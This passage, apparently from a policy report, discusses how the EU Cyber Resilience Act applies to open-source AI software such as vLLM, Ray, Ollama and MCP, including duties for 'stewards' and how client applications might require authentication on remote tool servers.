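The Cyber Resilience Act takes account of this. Volunteers who make no money from their software have no duties under it. The Act puts only light duties on "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some problems, but it can't be fined. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that now hosts vLLM, Ray and MCP, may be a steward for all three. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law considers the status of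 stewards unresolved as well.

The Act will affect AI software unevenly because its requirements depend on whether the software is offered commercially. Ollama is a company with a paid service, so the worry about burdening volunteers hardly applies to it, and its software runs on about three quarters of the open servers in the earlier estimate. The MCP kits, whose open servers can expose customer records, would probably be exempt from the requirement for secure defaults.

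MCP's designers also pass the responsibility on. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes that, according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce consent or tool safety, which leaves both to whoever builds the applications and servers. Those applications include ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, so a few large companies have some leverage even without a law. Their applications could refuse to connect to a remote tool server that doesn't require a login, unless its developer had marked it as public. A stranger could still get in with another client, but the developer would see the error on the first test, probably before connecting any customer data.
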